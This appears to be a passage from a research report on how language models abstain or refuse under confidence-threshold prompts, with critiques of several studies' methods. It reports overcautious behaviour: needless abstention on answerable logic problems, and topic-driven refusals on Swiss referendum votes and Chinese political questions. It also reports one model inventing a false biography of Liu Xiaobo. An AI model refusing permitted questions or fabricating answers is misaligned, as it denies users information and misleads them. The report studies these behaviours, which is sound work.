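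This explanation is not fully satisfactory. A calibrated model that gets 68% of questions right should have an average confidence near 68%, and DeepSeek's calibration error on these questions, about 11 points, is too small to bring the average down to 46%. DeepSeek could also write up to 5,000 tokens (short pieces of text), while the other models could write at most three. Anything it wrote before its final choice could have changed that choice.

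GPT-4o's threshold is also less certain than it appears in the table. The 77% figure matches a regression that includes twelve other features of each question, with those features held at their averages. A regression on confidence alone gives 2.746 / 4.871, or 56%. By that figure, DeepSeek has the higher threshold, and there is much less to explain. Comparisons of implicit thresholds should use the same regression for every model.

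Confidence predicted abstention in all four models, but it left a lot unexplained. For GPT-4o, confidence alone scored 0.11 on a scale where 0 is no better than assuming the overall abstention rate for every question and 1 is perfect. The confidence that models reported in words also helped predict abstention, but it was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. A model may therefore abstain because of reported confidence that has little to do with whether its answer is right.

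### Changing confidence inside one model

Models differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to show what causes abstention. The steering experiment described earlier, the third phase of the study by Kumaran and colleagues, avoids this by changing the confidence of a single model, Gemma 3 27B. To find the steering direction, the researchers chose 25 questions on which Gemma strongly preferred a real option to abstaining and 25 on which it only slightly preferred one, then averaged its internal activity over each set. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly, so the difference between the two averages could not simply reflect whether its answers were right.

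Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of the test questions. Steering it toward low confidence raised that rate to as much as 66.5%, and steering it toward high confidence lowered it to as little as 7.0%. Conditional accuracy changed much less, from 59.2% at the low-confidence end to 53.7% at the other. Gemma's abstention rate thus varied by almost 60 points, more than the difference between Gemma and DeepSeek in the second phase.

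By one estimate, about 67% of this effect went through confidence and 26% through the decision rule, but the evidence for this split is weaker than the evidence for the change in abstention itself. Gemma abstains when the fifth option is the most probable, and the confidence measure includes that option's probability. The measure therefore partly overlaps with the outcome, so the share due to confidence may be overstated.

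A penalty for wrong answers should instead change the threshold and leave confidence unchanged. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models' stated confidence stayed flat as the penalty rose. Their failure to abstain under a high penalty therefore came from the decision rule, not from a loss of information about their own uncertainty.

### Belief in the prompt

The second-phase prompt offered a fifth option and included a warning that "some questions may have NO correct answer among the options", along with the phrase "better to be safe than sorry". Every question did have a correct option. A model that treated the warning as true had an extra reason to abstain, unrelated to whether it could answer the question. The first-phase prompt did not contain the warning, so first-phase confidence cannot reflect its effect.

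Belief in the warning could look like a stricter threshold. Suppose a model assigns probability q to one of the options being right, and has confidence C in its choice if one is. Its overall chance of being right is q × C. If it abstains when that chance is below 60%, it abstains when C is below 60%/q. A model that ignores the warning has q = 1 and a measured threshold of 60%. A model with q = 0.8 has a measured threshold of 75%, even though both abstain at the same overall chance of being right. That 15-point difference is larger than the one between Qwen and GPT-4o.

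Running the same questions with and without the warning would measure this. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, made a similar comparison on questions where the warning was true. They removed the right option from 1,118 multiple-choice maths questions, so abstaining was always correct, and told the models they would lose points for a wrong choice. One version of the prompt gave only the scoring rules, while another also included an instruction to abstain if no option was valid.

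When the prompt explained only the scoring, Gemini 3.0 Flash picked an invalid option on 31% of the questions and GPT-4.1-nano on 76%. Adding the instruction lowered those rates to 9% and 46%. Raising the penalty from half a point to 2 points changed no model's rate by more than two percentage points. Missing knowledge probably does not explain the remaining errors, because Kim and Jung calculated these rates only on questions that the model had answered correctly in every run of the original test.

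Models also differ widely in how they respond to the same instruction. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) gave eleven models questions with the correct option deleted and told them they could reply that none of the options was right. They gave false answers to between 12% and 97.5% of the questions, depending on the model.

Some evidence suggests that doubting an answer and judging a question unanswerable are different processes inside a model. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, studied five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. The probability a model gave to its own answer predicted moderately well whether the answer was right, but it was almost no help in identifying real users' questions that rested on a false premise, scoring at most 0.58 where 0.5 is chance. A simple classifier that used the model's internal activity scored 0.69 to 0.73, so the models held some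 information about false premises that their confidence did not reflect.

Wagner also found that a model told to check premises disputed true ones as well as false ones. A warning like the one in the second-phase prompt could similarly make a model more likely to abstain on any question, including those it can answer. If so, it would raise abstention most in the models that follow instructions most closely, and an evaluator could mistake this for a better ability to recognize questions they can't answer.

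### The pull of an extra option

The reasons given so far for choosing the extra option all involve doubt about the answer or the question. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* that offering the option can itself lead a model to choose it. They call this Abstention Inflation.

In one experiment, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite were given 1,000 logic problems, each with a set of statements and a conclusion to label true or false. Every conclusion was either true or false given the statements. When "Unknown" was added as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time on average, and accuracy fell by 19.8 points. The effect varied by model. On the harder of the two problem sets, GPT-5.4-nano chose "Unknown" on 69% of problems and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite on 39%.

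The researchers then replaced "Unknown" with an unrelated word, either "Triangular" or "Cerulean". The models chose these words almost as often, with no rate changing by more than 6.2 points. Ling and colleagues conclude that the presence of an extra option matters more than its meaning. But one model explained that it would use "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty", which suggests that a model might choose the odd option because it is unsure and has no proper way to say so. The test shows that the label hardly matters, but it does not show that the models were sure of the answer.

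A better test is to remove the option to abstain and ask again. The models were then right on about 66% of the problems they had skipped, against 50% for guessing. If they could solve some of these problems and guessed on the rest, they could solve about 32% of them, since 0.32 + 0.68/2 = 0.66. On this estimate, roughly a third of the abstentions were unnecessary, which only partly supports Ling and colleagues' conclusion that the models could answer but chose not to. The skipped problems were also harder than average, since the models' accuracy on the full set without the option was 79%.

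The models' written reasoning gives a similar figure. The researchers used a separate classifier to identify the conclusion each piece of reasoning supported. In 41% of cases where a model chose "Unknown", its reasoning had reached the correct label. The models also tended to abstain on the same problems. When the researchers repeated the problems three times, the models chose "Unknown" all three times on 66% of those they had originally skipped, compared with the 8% expected if each choice had been independent.

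The same change had little effect on multiple-choice questions. Across four sets of science, medical, general and logical reasoning questions, the models chose "Unknown" 0.2% to 7.4% of the time, and accuracy never fell by more than 4.2 points. Format does not explain the contrast with true/false questions, because relabelling the true/false options as A, B and C made little difference.

One possible reason is that "Unknown" can be a correct answer to a logic problem. Both problem sets originally included conclusions that the statements neither prove nor disprove, and a model that fails to find a proof may treat the conclusion as one of these. The models chose "Unknown" more often on problems that needed more steps. When the researchers asked why, the models attributed at least 94.6% of these choices to the problem being unanswerable and almost none to their own inability. If this explanation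 is right, many of the choices were wrong answers about logic rather than abstentions. It cannot be the full explanation, since the rate of "Unknown" answers could exceed 20% even on problems that needed only one to three steps.

Training and model size both affect how often a model abstains under the same prompt. Ling and colleagues tested four sizes of Gemma 4, each before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. In the smaller models, tuning raised both accuracy and the use of "Unknown". At larger sizes, the tuned versions chose "Unknown" less often and the untuned versions chose it more often, which closed most of the gap between them in the two largest models. The researchers suspect that tuning rewards "I don't know" in the same way whether the question has no answer or is too hard for the model. Later training can also reduce abstention,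 as Kirichenko and colleagues found for models trained to reason at length.

Specifying the allowed replies in the prompt can have an even larger effect. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models on short factual questions, with a prompt that told them to abstain if their probability of being right was below 75%. Adding one line that limited the reply to an answer or the words "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. The questions, models and stated threshold stayed the same, so neither the models' knowledge nor the threshold can explain the rise.

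Given these results, comparing two models on a single wording is risky. GPT-5.4-nano's rate was 69% and Gemini's was 39%, but the two differed by less than two points on every set of multiple-choice questions. The first comparison alone might suggest that GPT-5.4-nano is the more cautious model.

### Refusals that follow the subject

A rule that a developer has trained into a model depends on the request's topic, wording or language, and has little to do with how difficult the request is. Political questions offer the clearest examples.

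In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) asked nine models how they would vote in 48 Swiss referendums and told them to reply only yes or no. The questions came in Switzerland's four national languages, with three amounts of text from the official government booklets. Given a short summary in German, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused on 98% of the votes. With the full text, including arguments for and against, it refused on only 13%. With a short summary in Romansh, which about 60,000 people speak regularly, it refused on 54%.

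Grok 4.20 moved in the opposite direction. With the two longer versions of the text, it refused on 22% to 27% of the votes in German and 50% to 73% in French, but with the short summaries on fewer than 9%. For the same political proposals, a comparison using short German summaries would therefore find that Gemini refuses far more often than Grok, and one using the full German text would find the reverse.

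Some of these replies may not have been refusals, because Barmettler sorted them by keyword and counted any ambiguous or multi-paragraph reply as a refusal. Grok may have written longer replies when given more text, which could have raised its refusal count. Mistral Large had a refusal rate of 42% on the short Romansh summaries, which could reflect poor Romansh as easily as a rule about politics. Gemini's 98% is harder to explain this way, because it handles German well and the prompt asked for a single word.

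Missing replies also changed the apparent politics of the models. Mistral voted yes on 17% of the proposals in German and on 82% of those it answered in Romansh. The Romansh figure is based on about 28 replies, and it would drop to about 48% if every missing reply counted as a no. Barmettler left Gemini out of the vote analysis.

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, studied refusals that may have a legal cause. Chinese rules that took effect in August 2023 require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Developers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment before release. Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models from 2023 and 2025 145 questions about Chinese politics, in most cases 100 times each.

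When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time. The ChatGLM version studied came out before the rules took effect, which fits a legal explanation, but Pan and Xu note that its academic origins could also account for its lower rate.

A serious alternative explanation is that models trained on Chinese text may not know the answers, because decades of censorship have removed much political material from the Chinese internet. Pan and Xu tested this with two comparisons. The models refused less often in English than in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. On 30 less sensitive questions, the gap between the two groups shrank considerably.

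The comparison by sensitivity is the more useful of the two, because a general tendency to abstain would also have appeared on the less sensitive questions. The comparison by language is weaker, because a model that never learned a fact cannot state it in either language. Neither comparison fully rules out missing knowledge as an explanation, since the less sensitive questions exclude dissidents and repressive events, the subjects that Chinese text probably covers least. Pan and Xu caution that their study is observational and does not establish that the rules caused the refusals.

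Their measure also combines two kinds of abstention. It counts short replies that contain phrases such as "I cannot" or "I don't know", so some of the recorded refusals may express uncertainty. It misses other replies that withhold information. When asked about Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, one Chinese model replied that he was a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. An evaluator who counted only refusals would record that reply as an answer.

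## Testing whether a model follows the instruction to abstain

A model that answers every question despite an instruction to abstain, as Model C did, may make no use of its confidence, or it may have usable confidence but not follow the instruction. Five tests help distinguish these explanations, starting with the one that takes the least effort.

| Test | What an obedient model with useful confidence does | What a failure suggests |
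|---|---|---|
| An order that leaves no choice | Abstains on every question, or on none | The model is not acting on the instruction |
| A threshold that rises in steps | Abstains more as the threshold rises | The model ignores the number |
| A count of the right and wrong answers lost | Loses a larger share of its wrong answers | Its confidence is poor, or it abstains for other reasons |
| A second wording | Behaves much the same | The first result depended on the wording |
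| A separate instruction-following score | Scores well | The model has trouble with instructions in general |

### An order that leaves no choice

If a prompt tells a model to answer only when it is more than 100% confident, a model that follows the instruction should never answer. If the threshold is 0%, it should answer every question. Neither result depends on how much the model knows or how accurate its confidence is, so a clear failure on either test suggests that the model isn't following the instruction.

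Kumaran and colleagues told models to answer if they were more than T% confident and to abstain if they were less than T% confident. When T is 100, these instructions don't cover a model that is exactly 100% confident, which an overconfident model could often be. An evaluator can avoid this gap by telling the model to abstain on every question, regardless of its confidence.

Low thresholds can reveal the opposite failure, abstaining when the model should answer. Moon points out that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions in that study when the threshold was only 10%. Each question had four options, and this prompt, unlike the earlier one, didn't warn that some questions might have no correct option. The likeliest option should therefore have had at least a 25% chance of being right, so GPT-4o should have answered every question.

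A heavy penalty for errors provides a less decisive test. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gave 11 frontier models prompts that offered 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and as low as −100 for a wrong answer. A penalty of 100 points corresponds to a confidence threshold of 100/101, or about 99%. One of the three question sets was GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. A good model could reasonably be more than 99% sure of many of its answers, so it could answer most of the set without disobeying. The model also has to work out the threshold from the points, so it might fail because it miscalculates.

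### A threshold that rises in steps

A model can pass the 100% test by abstaining whenever a prompt mentions abstention. Moon's small open models came close to this under the added line described earlier, which brought their average abstention rate to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by 0.8 points with that line and by 5.5 points without it. Anyone who saw only the 91% might have concluded that the models were applying the threshold.

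Moon also checked whether models were consistent on individual questions. A model that skips a question at one threshold shouldn't answer it at a higher one if its confidence stays the same. Without the added line, the models broke this rule on 13.5% of questions on average, and one model broke it on 40.1%. Moon cautions that the stated threshold could change a model's confidence, and that some of the violations could be noise.

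A model that abstains at the same rate at every threshold may still be following the instruction. If it is less than 50% sure of nearly every answer, it should abstain just as often at 50% as at 90%. One of Moon's models, OLMo 3, abstained on 483 of 500 questions at the 50% threshold with the added line. When the prompt told it never to abstain, it got 32% of those questions right. A graded test therefore needs some low thresholds, at which even an unsure model ought to answer.

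Larger models seem to respond more to the instruction. Moon describes a case study by Kalai and colleagues in which four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose. But they still answered too often, and at thresholds of 75% and 90% all four scored worse than a model that abstained on everything.

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told models the payoffs for answering and for abstaining. According to Moon, the models' decisions depended much more on the reward for abstaining than on the penalty for errors. A test that varied only the penalty could therefore miss a real response to the payoffs.

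### Phase 4 and its decision model

In the fourth phase of their study, Kumaran and colleagues used the same 1,000 four-option questions and varied the instructed threshold from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. GPT-4o, Qwen 80B and DeepSeek 671B all received the same prompt, which told them to choose an answer and silently rate, from 0 to 100, the probability that an all-knowing "oracle" model would judge it correct. If this confidence was above the threshold, the model was to output the number of its answer. If it was below, the model was to output 5, which stood for asking an oracle for advice.

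The researchers then fitted a logistic model to the decisions:

P(abstain) = σ(β₀ + β_T × T + β_C × C + β_D × D)

T is now the instructed threshold and C is the model's confidence from the first phase, both in percent. D is again how easy the question is, from 0 to 1. Leaving D aside, the same model can take a form that is easier to interpret:

P(abstain) = σ((T − T\*) / τ), where T\* = scale × C + shift

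T\* is the instructed threshold at which the model is equally likely to answer and to abstain. The scale, −β_C/β_T, is how many points T\* rises when confidence rises by one point. The shift, −β₀/β_T, changes T\* by the same amount at every level of confidence, and a negative shift means more abstention. The policy temperature, τ, now equals 1/β_T and is measured in points of threshold. A calibrated model that followed the instruction perfectly would have a scale of 1, a shift of 0 and a policy temperature close to 0.

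GPT-4o has a scale of 1.80, a shift of −97.6 and a policy temperature of 31.0. At 80% confidence, its T\* is 1.80 × 80 − 97.6, or about 46%. A model that followed the instruction exactly would, at that confidence, answer at every threshold below 80% and abstain at every threshold above it. Under this fit, GPT-4o at 80% confidence abstains 18% of the time at a threshold of 0%, 53% at 50%, 75% at 80% and 85% at 100%. Its abstention rate rises only gradually with the threshold, and it is more cautious than the prompt requires. When its confidence is below about 54%, T\* is negative, so GPT-4o is more likely to abstain than to answer even at a threshold of zero, which is consistent with its high abstention rate at the 10% threshold.

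| | GPT-4o | Qwen 80B | DeepSeek 671B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | 1.80 | 1.49 | 1.05 |
| Shift | −97.6 | −52.3 | −8.5 |
| Policy temperature | 31.0 | 29.3 | 39.3 |
| T\* at 80% confidence | 46% | 67% | 76% |

The values of T\* in the last row leave out D, which is the same as setting it to zero, so they describe a question that GPT-4o got wrong in all 20 of the runs used to measure difficulty. On such a question, DeepSeek appears to follow the instruction most closely of the three models, answering slightly less readily than the prompt allows, and Kumaran and colleagues describe it as nearly perfectly calibrated. For a question of average difficulty, with D at about 0.65, DeepSeek's T\* rises to about 96%, and it answers more readily than the prompt allows. The same correction adds only about 3 points for Qwen and makes little difference for GPT-4o. DeepSeek's high policy temperature may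 also be partly due to the random sampling of its replies, since the other models always gave their most probable reply.

The apparent effect of the threshold depends on which run the confidence comes from. With GPT-4o's first-phase confidence, abstention had a correlation of −0.69 with confidence and 0.63 with the threshold. With confidence measured under the threshold prompt, the correlations were −0.91 and 0.11. The instruction had already affected this second confidence measure, so an evaluator using it would wrongly conclude that the threshold hardly mattered.

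### Supplying the confidence

A graded test can also remove the model's own confidence from the decision. Moon showed each model an answer it had given earlier, stated the probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain under a given threshold. The stated probability ranged from 20% to 95%, and the threshold from 50% to 90%. Moon then measured how far the threshold changed each model's decisions, with a score of 0 for ignoring the threshold and 1 for following the rule exactly. The 12 small models averaged 0.037.

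Poor self-knowledge is a less likely explanation for this failure, because the prompt stated the probability. It could still explain the failure in some models, whose decisions depended about as much on their own assessment of the answer as on the stated probability. The models also did better on an abstract version without a question, averaging 0.182, so seeing their own answer may have made them less likely to follow the rule.

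Qwen3-14B, which Moon tested on fewer questions, had the opposite problem. It scored 0.46 when the prompt stated the probability, which suggests that it could apply a threshold at least roughly. But when it had to judge its own answers, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased its abstention by only 3.4 points. The model seems to have trouble using its own confidence to decide whether to abstain, so a clearer explanation of the rule might not help.

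### Gemma 3 27B under the same prompt

Under the prompt that had worked on GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and on an average of 34.4% above that. In the second phase, Gemma had used its confidence to decide when to abstain, so it had the ability but rarely used it under this prompt. The difference between the models therefore doesn't show that only GPT-4o can detect when it is likely to be wrong.

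Kumaran and colleagues attribute this to differences in how well models follow instructions, but they did not test this. Gemma abstained when the prompt was reworded, which shows that the wording matters but not which part of the original wording caused the problem.

Gemma may have followed the instruction but been overconfident. The prompt required Gemma to rate its own answers, and if it silently rated most of them above 80%, it was right to keep answering until the threshold passed that level. In a separate test, the confidence that Gemma stated in words was indeed poorly calibrated. Overconfidence is harder to reconcile with Gemma's behavior at the highest thresholds. If the 34.4% abstention rate is the average for the 90% and 100% thresholds, Gemma abstained on at most 69% of questions at 100%, so it answered at least 31%. Overconfidence could explain those answers only if Gemma rated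 each of them at exactly 100%, where the prompt has its loophole.

Other possible causes are in the prompt. Choosing 5 meant asking an oracle for advice, and Gemma may have treated that as a request for help it did not need. The prompt also told the model to rate its answer first, but added "do NOT output anything (including this number) yet". Gemma could write no more than three tokens, so it had to choose an answer, rate it and compare the rating with the threshold without writing out any of these steps. GPT-4o had the same limit and did better. The prompt also described the options as 1 to 4 and mentioned 5 only in the rule about confidence.

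The reworded prompt kept the oracle, the silent rating and the unlisted fifth option, so none of these can have been enough by itself to stop Gemma from abstaining, though any of them might have contributed in combination with the original phrasing. An evaluator could find out more by changing one feature at a time, such as by calling option 5 "I don't know", adding it to the list of options, or having the model write down its confidence before it answers. Written ratings would be especially useful. If nearly all of them were above 90%, overconfidence would be the likely cause. If many were below the threshold and Gemma answered anyway, it would be failing to apply the rule.

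One of the reported statistics does not fit the rest. According to the paper, a logistic regression found no significant effect of the threshold on Gemma's abstention under the original prompt, with a slope of 0.0012 and a p value of 0.086. A slope that small would raise an abstention rate of 5% to only about 5.6% as the threshold went from 0% to 100%. A rise from 5% to 34.4% requires a change in log-odds about 20 times as large, which would be highly significant with 1,000 questions at each threshold. The regression may have covered only some of the thresholds, or one of the figures may be wrong. The paper has since appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, and that version is worth checking before citing the p value. Judging by the percentages alone, Gemma did respond to the threshold, but late and weakly.

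### Which answers abstention removes

A model could pass the graded test without using its confidence if it abstained at random, and more often at higher thresholds. To rule this out, an evaluator needs the model's answers to the same questions from a run in which it could not abstain.

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right in that run, then abstains on 50 of the 100 when the prompt allows it. Random abstention would remove about 30 right answers and 20 wrong ones, leaving conditional accuracy at 60%. If abstention instead removes 20 right answers (a third of them) and 30 wrong ones (three quarters), conditional accuracy rises to 80%. In phase 4, GPT-4o's conditional accuracy rose by roughly 1.1 points for every 10-point increase in the threshold, so its abstentions fell more heavily on wrong answers, though the effect was modest.

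If a model fails this test, its confidence may be uninformative, or it may be informative but not used to decide when to abstain. To find out which, the evaluator can ignore the model's own abstentions and discard its least confident answers. If this improves accuracy and the model's own abstentions do not, the model had informative confidence but did not use it. Moon reports this pattern in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, where abstention barely changed as the stated penalty rose, yet applying a threshold afterwards to the models' stated confidence improved their scores.

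For a fair comparison, the evaluator should discard as many answers as the model skipped. Moon did this with a confidence measure called P(True), which comes from asking the model in a fresh chat whether its answer is correct. On average, the 12 models' own abstentions discarded about 7 more right answers per 100 than the P(True) rule did. But this average ranged from 1 to 15 depending on how Moon handled answers that changed from one prompt to another, and some individual models chose which answers to skip better than P(True) did. A small difference on this test is therefore weak evidence that a model is ignoring its confidence.

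### A second wording

Moon also tried several wordings at a fixed threshold of 75%. The original wording gave an average abstention rate of 20%, and two paraphrases gave 35% and 10%. Stating the rule as points for right and wrong answers gave 24%. Asking for a brief reply lowered the rate to 9%, while permitting the model to abstain without stating a threshold raised it to 55%. The gap between the two paraphrases is far larger than any effect of the threshold in the same models, so a test with one wording could make a model seem to follow or ignore the instruction by chance.

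Training a model to abstain does not necessarily solve the problem. After Moon trained OLMo 3 on prompts that stated a threshold, the model answered only 1% of questions when the threshold was 75%. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised the share it answered to at least 93%.

Wording unrelated to the abstention rule can also greatly change how often a model abstains. Pagadala and colleagues tested prompts in which the user insists on a wrong answer and asks the model to confirm it. When the supplied documents did not contain the right answer, adding this claim raised abstention by 41.3 points in gpt-oss and 21.1 points in Qwen3.5. Abstention fell by only 1.5 points in Gemma 4 31B, and Nemotron hardly ever abstained with any version of the prompt.

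When the wrong answer appeared as the assistant's own confident reply, abstention fell by 31.9 points for Gemma and 6.7 for gpt-oss. By contrast, the insisting user had a large effect on gpt-oss and almost none on Gemma. Changing the wording can therefore affect the gap between two models as well as their individual rates.

The cause of these shifts is uncertain because the insisting version changed the speaker, the wording and the request for confirmation at once, and the researchers counted some refusals to confirm as abstentions. Each model also had its own set of questions and its own wrong answers, so effect sizes are not strictly comparable between models. Gemma's abstention rate had less room to rise, since it was already about 71% when the user made no claim. An evaluator who tests a second wording should change only the abstention instruction in the prompt.

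### General instruction-following scores

Benchmarks of instruction following can show whether a model that fails these tests also struggles with other instructions. IFEval, an early benchmark, has 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a word count or a required keyword. Leading models now score close to perfect on it. Its successor, IFBench, added 58 new types of requirement that are kept separate from those available for training.

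Models still differ widely on harder tests. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) placed requirements from IFBench in conversations of 4 to 10 user turns and passed a model only if its final reply met every one. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 48.4% of these tasks and Qwen3.5 4B passed 14.8%; the average across 14 models was 25.1%. On a second set of tasks, about matters such as tone and audience, pass rates ranged from 53.0% to 76.5%, and Claude Opus 4.6 came first. The two rankings agreed closely overall, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 was sixth on one and third on the other. The seven open-weight models also tested on IFBench ranked in a similar order there, with scores about twice as high as on the new tasks.

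Some of the spread in pass rates comes from the models' settings. Letting Qwen3.5 27B reason before replying raised its pass rate on the first set from 22.3% to 37.6%. In the main comparison, the proprietary models reasoned first, but only one of the open-weight models did. A general instruction-following score helps interpret an abstention test only if the model had the same settings in both.

Even with matching settings, a high score does not show that a model will obey an instruction to abstain. *LIFT* (2026) compares several of these benchmarks and lists IFBench as having requirements about style but none about content. A program can check a word count but not whether a model was less than 70% sure of its answer. A model could follow every instruction about format and still fail to abstain correctly, which requires it to estimate its confidence, compare it with a number, and withhold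 an answer it could have given.

DeepSeek showed the reverse in the study by Kumaran and colleagues. The prompt asked for a single number with no words, but DeepSeek wrote at length. It would have lost points on a test of format, yet it abstained more often as the instructed threshold rose, and its scale was closer to 1 than GPT-4o's or Qwen's.

A control instruction with the same structure as the abstention instruction would be more informative than a general instruction-following score. The evaluator could keep the questions and options but tell the model to output 5 if the question contains a year and to answer otherwise. Applying this rule doesn't require judging confidence. If a model follows it but ignores the confidence threshold, the model can evidently handle a conditional instruction and an unlisted fifth option, so its trouble probably lies in judging its confidence or comparing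 it with the threshold. If the model also fails the control, its low abstention rate is very weak evidence about its confidence.

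## Rephrasing the prompt so that each model engages

A model that ignores one wording of an instruction may follow another, so an evaluator can reword the prompt until the model engages, meaning that it answers some questions and abstains on others as the task requires. Kumaran and colleagues did this for Gemma 3 27B after their first threshold prompt failed. The new prompt made Gemma usable in the experiment, but Gemma then received different instructions from the other models. How much that matters depends on how the evaluator found the new wording and what comparison the results have to support.

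### From candidate wordings to a main run

The evaluator has to decide what must stay fixed across paraphrases before writing any. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a tutorial on language models as graders of students' English, counts a paraphrase that adds a grading criterion as a different instrument. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, holds the task, the inserted content, the answer format, the amount of reasoning and the scoring constant, whereas Kishore would let the output format vary. Messing's stricter rule is safer for abstention, because Moon's single added line about the allowed replies sharply raised abstention.

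Every paraphrase of a threshold prompt should keep the number, the direction of the comparison, the reply that counts as abstaining, and any penalty or warning. A paraphrase that adds "when in doubt, abstain" is not acceptable because it gives the model a new reason to abstain. Vocabulary, sentence structure and the order of harmless details can change. Another language model can write the candidate paraphrases. Kishore recommends six to ten wordings and warns that near-identical ones hide how sensitive a model is to wording.

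Before any data come in, two people should then confirm that the candidate prompts mean the same thing. Each reader should work through some invented cases, such as a model that prefers option 3, is 65% confident and has a threshold of 70%, and say what the prompt requires it to output. This is a better check than reading the prompts side by side, because two sentences can look equivalent and still differ in an unusual case. If the readers disagree about any case, the wording is ambiguous. The cases should include a confidence exactly equal to the threshold, which the prompts of Kumaran and colleagues leave undefined.

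The next step is to test the rephrased prompt where the correct behavior is known, such as with the instructions described earlier to abstain on every question or on none. The test needs both instructions because a wording that makes the model abstain regardless of the threshold would pass at the highest threshold, where the model should always abstain, but fail at the lowest, where it should never abstain.

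The evaluator should write down the rule for choosing among the wordings before seeing the trial results. One reasonable rule is to keep every wording that produces at least 90% abstention at the top and at most 10% at the bottom, then draw one at random if the main run needs only one. The evaluator could instead pick the wording with the highest abstention rate, but that favors the most extreme candidate. The rule should not use the quantity that the main experiment will estimate. For example, choosing the wording under which abstention tracks confidence most closely would bias the main experiment toward finding a close relationship between the two.

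The main run then needs new questions, because a small trial can make an ordinary wording look exceptional by chance. Suppose 20 wordings would each produce 90% abstention in the long run. If the evaluator tries each one on its own sample of 50 questions, the highest abstention rate will typically be about 97%. With 1,000 questions each, it would be only about 92%.

### Gemma's second prompt

Kumaran and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write 20 paraphrases of the prompt that had worked on GPT-4o, keeping its meaning and answer format. They tested the paraphrases on Gemma at an instructed threshold of 100%. Thirteen of the 20 produced more than 80% abstention, and they used the one that produced 100% abstention.

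| Part of the prompt | Original wording | Wording chosen for Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Picking an option | "which of the 4 options you think is the correct answer" | "Identify the choice that is correct" |
| Rating it | "First rate on a scale of 0–100" | "Begin by judging on a 0–100 scale" |
| Standard for the rating | "an oracle model that knows perfectly all the correct answers" | "an oracle model having perfect information" |
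| Keeping the rating silent | "do NOT output anything (including this number) yet" | "maintaining this judgment internally" |
| Above the threshold | "output just the number corresponding to your answer" | "state only the number of your choice" |
| Below the threshold | "you wish to seek the advice of an oracle LLM" | "you wish to access an oracle LLM for help" |
| Final reminder | "your answer should be a single number" | The same |

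Most readers would probably take the two prompts to mean the same thing, but their different uses of the word "answer" might matter. The original uses it for the option the model prefers and then, in the final reminder, for whatever the model outputs. A model could therefore take the reminder to mean that it must output one of the four options. The new prompt calls the option a "choice" and keeps "answer" for the output. It also replaces the original's capitalized order not to output anything with a milder phrase, which might also matter. Nobody has tested either explanation, but changing one phrase at a time in the original would test both.

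The result weakens another explanation for the first failure, that Gemma was overconfident. The new prompt still lets a model answer if it is exactly 100% confident, yet Gemma abstained on every question. Overconfidence could still have caused the first failure if the rewording changed Gemma's silent confidence ratings.

The original prompt and seven of the 20 paraphrases fell short of 80%. An evaluator who tried only one paraphrase would have had roughly a one-in-three chance of falling short again, and might have given up on Gemma.

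Under the chosen prompt, Gemma's abstention rose steeply with the instructed threshold. In the decision model described earlier, the coefficient over 11,000 replies was 0.060 for the threshold (z = 55.4) and −0.040 for confidence (z = −16.4). Gemma's scale (how much T\* rises with each point of confidence) was 0.66, and its shift was 1.0. Its policy temperature was 16.6, the lowest of the four models, so Gemma switched from answering to abstaining more sharply than the others.

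The fit also suggests that the prompt would have passed a test at the low end of the threshold range, though the selection rule had no such test. On a question of average difficulty, with 60% confidence, the fitted chance of abstaining is about 5% at a threshold of zero and 95% at a threshold of 100%.

Kumaran and colleagues also plot Gemma's replies averaged over all 20 paraphrases, but they report coefficients only for the chosen one. The counts above imply an average abstention rate between 53% and 93% at the 100% threshold. The average is a better guide to how Gemma responds to a typical paraphrase than the chosen prompt, which shows how it responds to favorable wording.

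### What the selection favored

Choosing a prompt because it produces abstention guarantees that abstention will appear in the results, but not that the model will abstain on the right questions. If Gemma had abstained at random, only more often at higher thresholds, the threshold coefficient would still have been large, but the confidence coefficient would have been close to zero.

The two coefficients therefore deserve different weight. The researchers selected for something close to a strong response to the threshold, so the z value of 55.4 is weak evidence about Gemma in general. They did not select for a response to confidence, so the negative confidence coefficient is a real finding. It also agrees with Gemma's behavior in the second phase, where nobody had tuned the prompt.

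But the effect is modest. On the 0-to-1 scale of fit used earlier, the threshold alone scores 0.342 for Gemma, and adding confidence raises this to 0.368. For GPT-4o, the same addition raises the score from 0.105 to 0.241. The effect for Gemma may be modest partly because the calibrated probabilities are a poor measure of the confidence it uses. Kumaran and colleagues also tested a fit with the threshold and several features of each question, which scored 0.376 for Gemma. Adding calibrated confidence raised the score to 0.395, while adding the confidence Gemma had stated in words instead raised it to 0.425.

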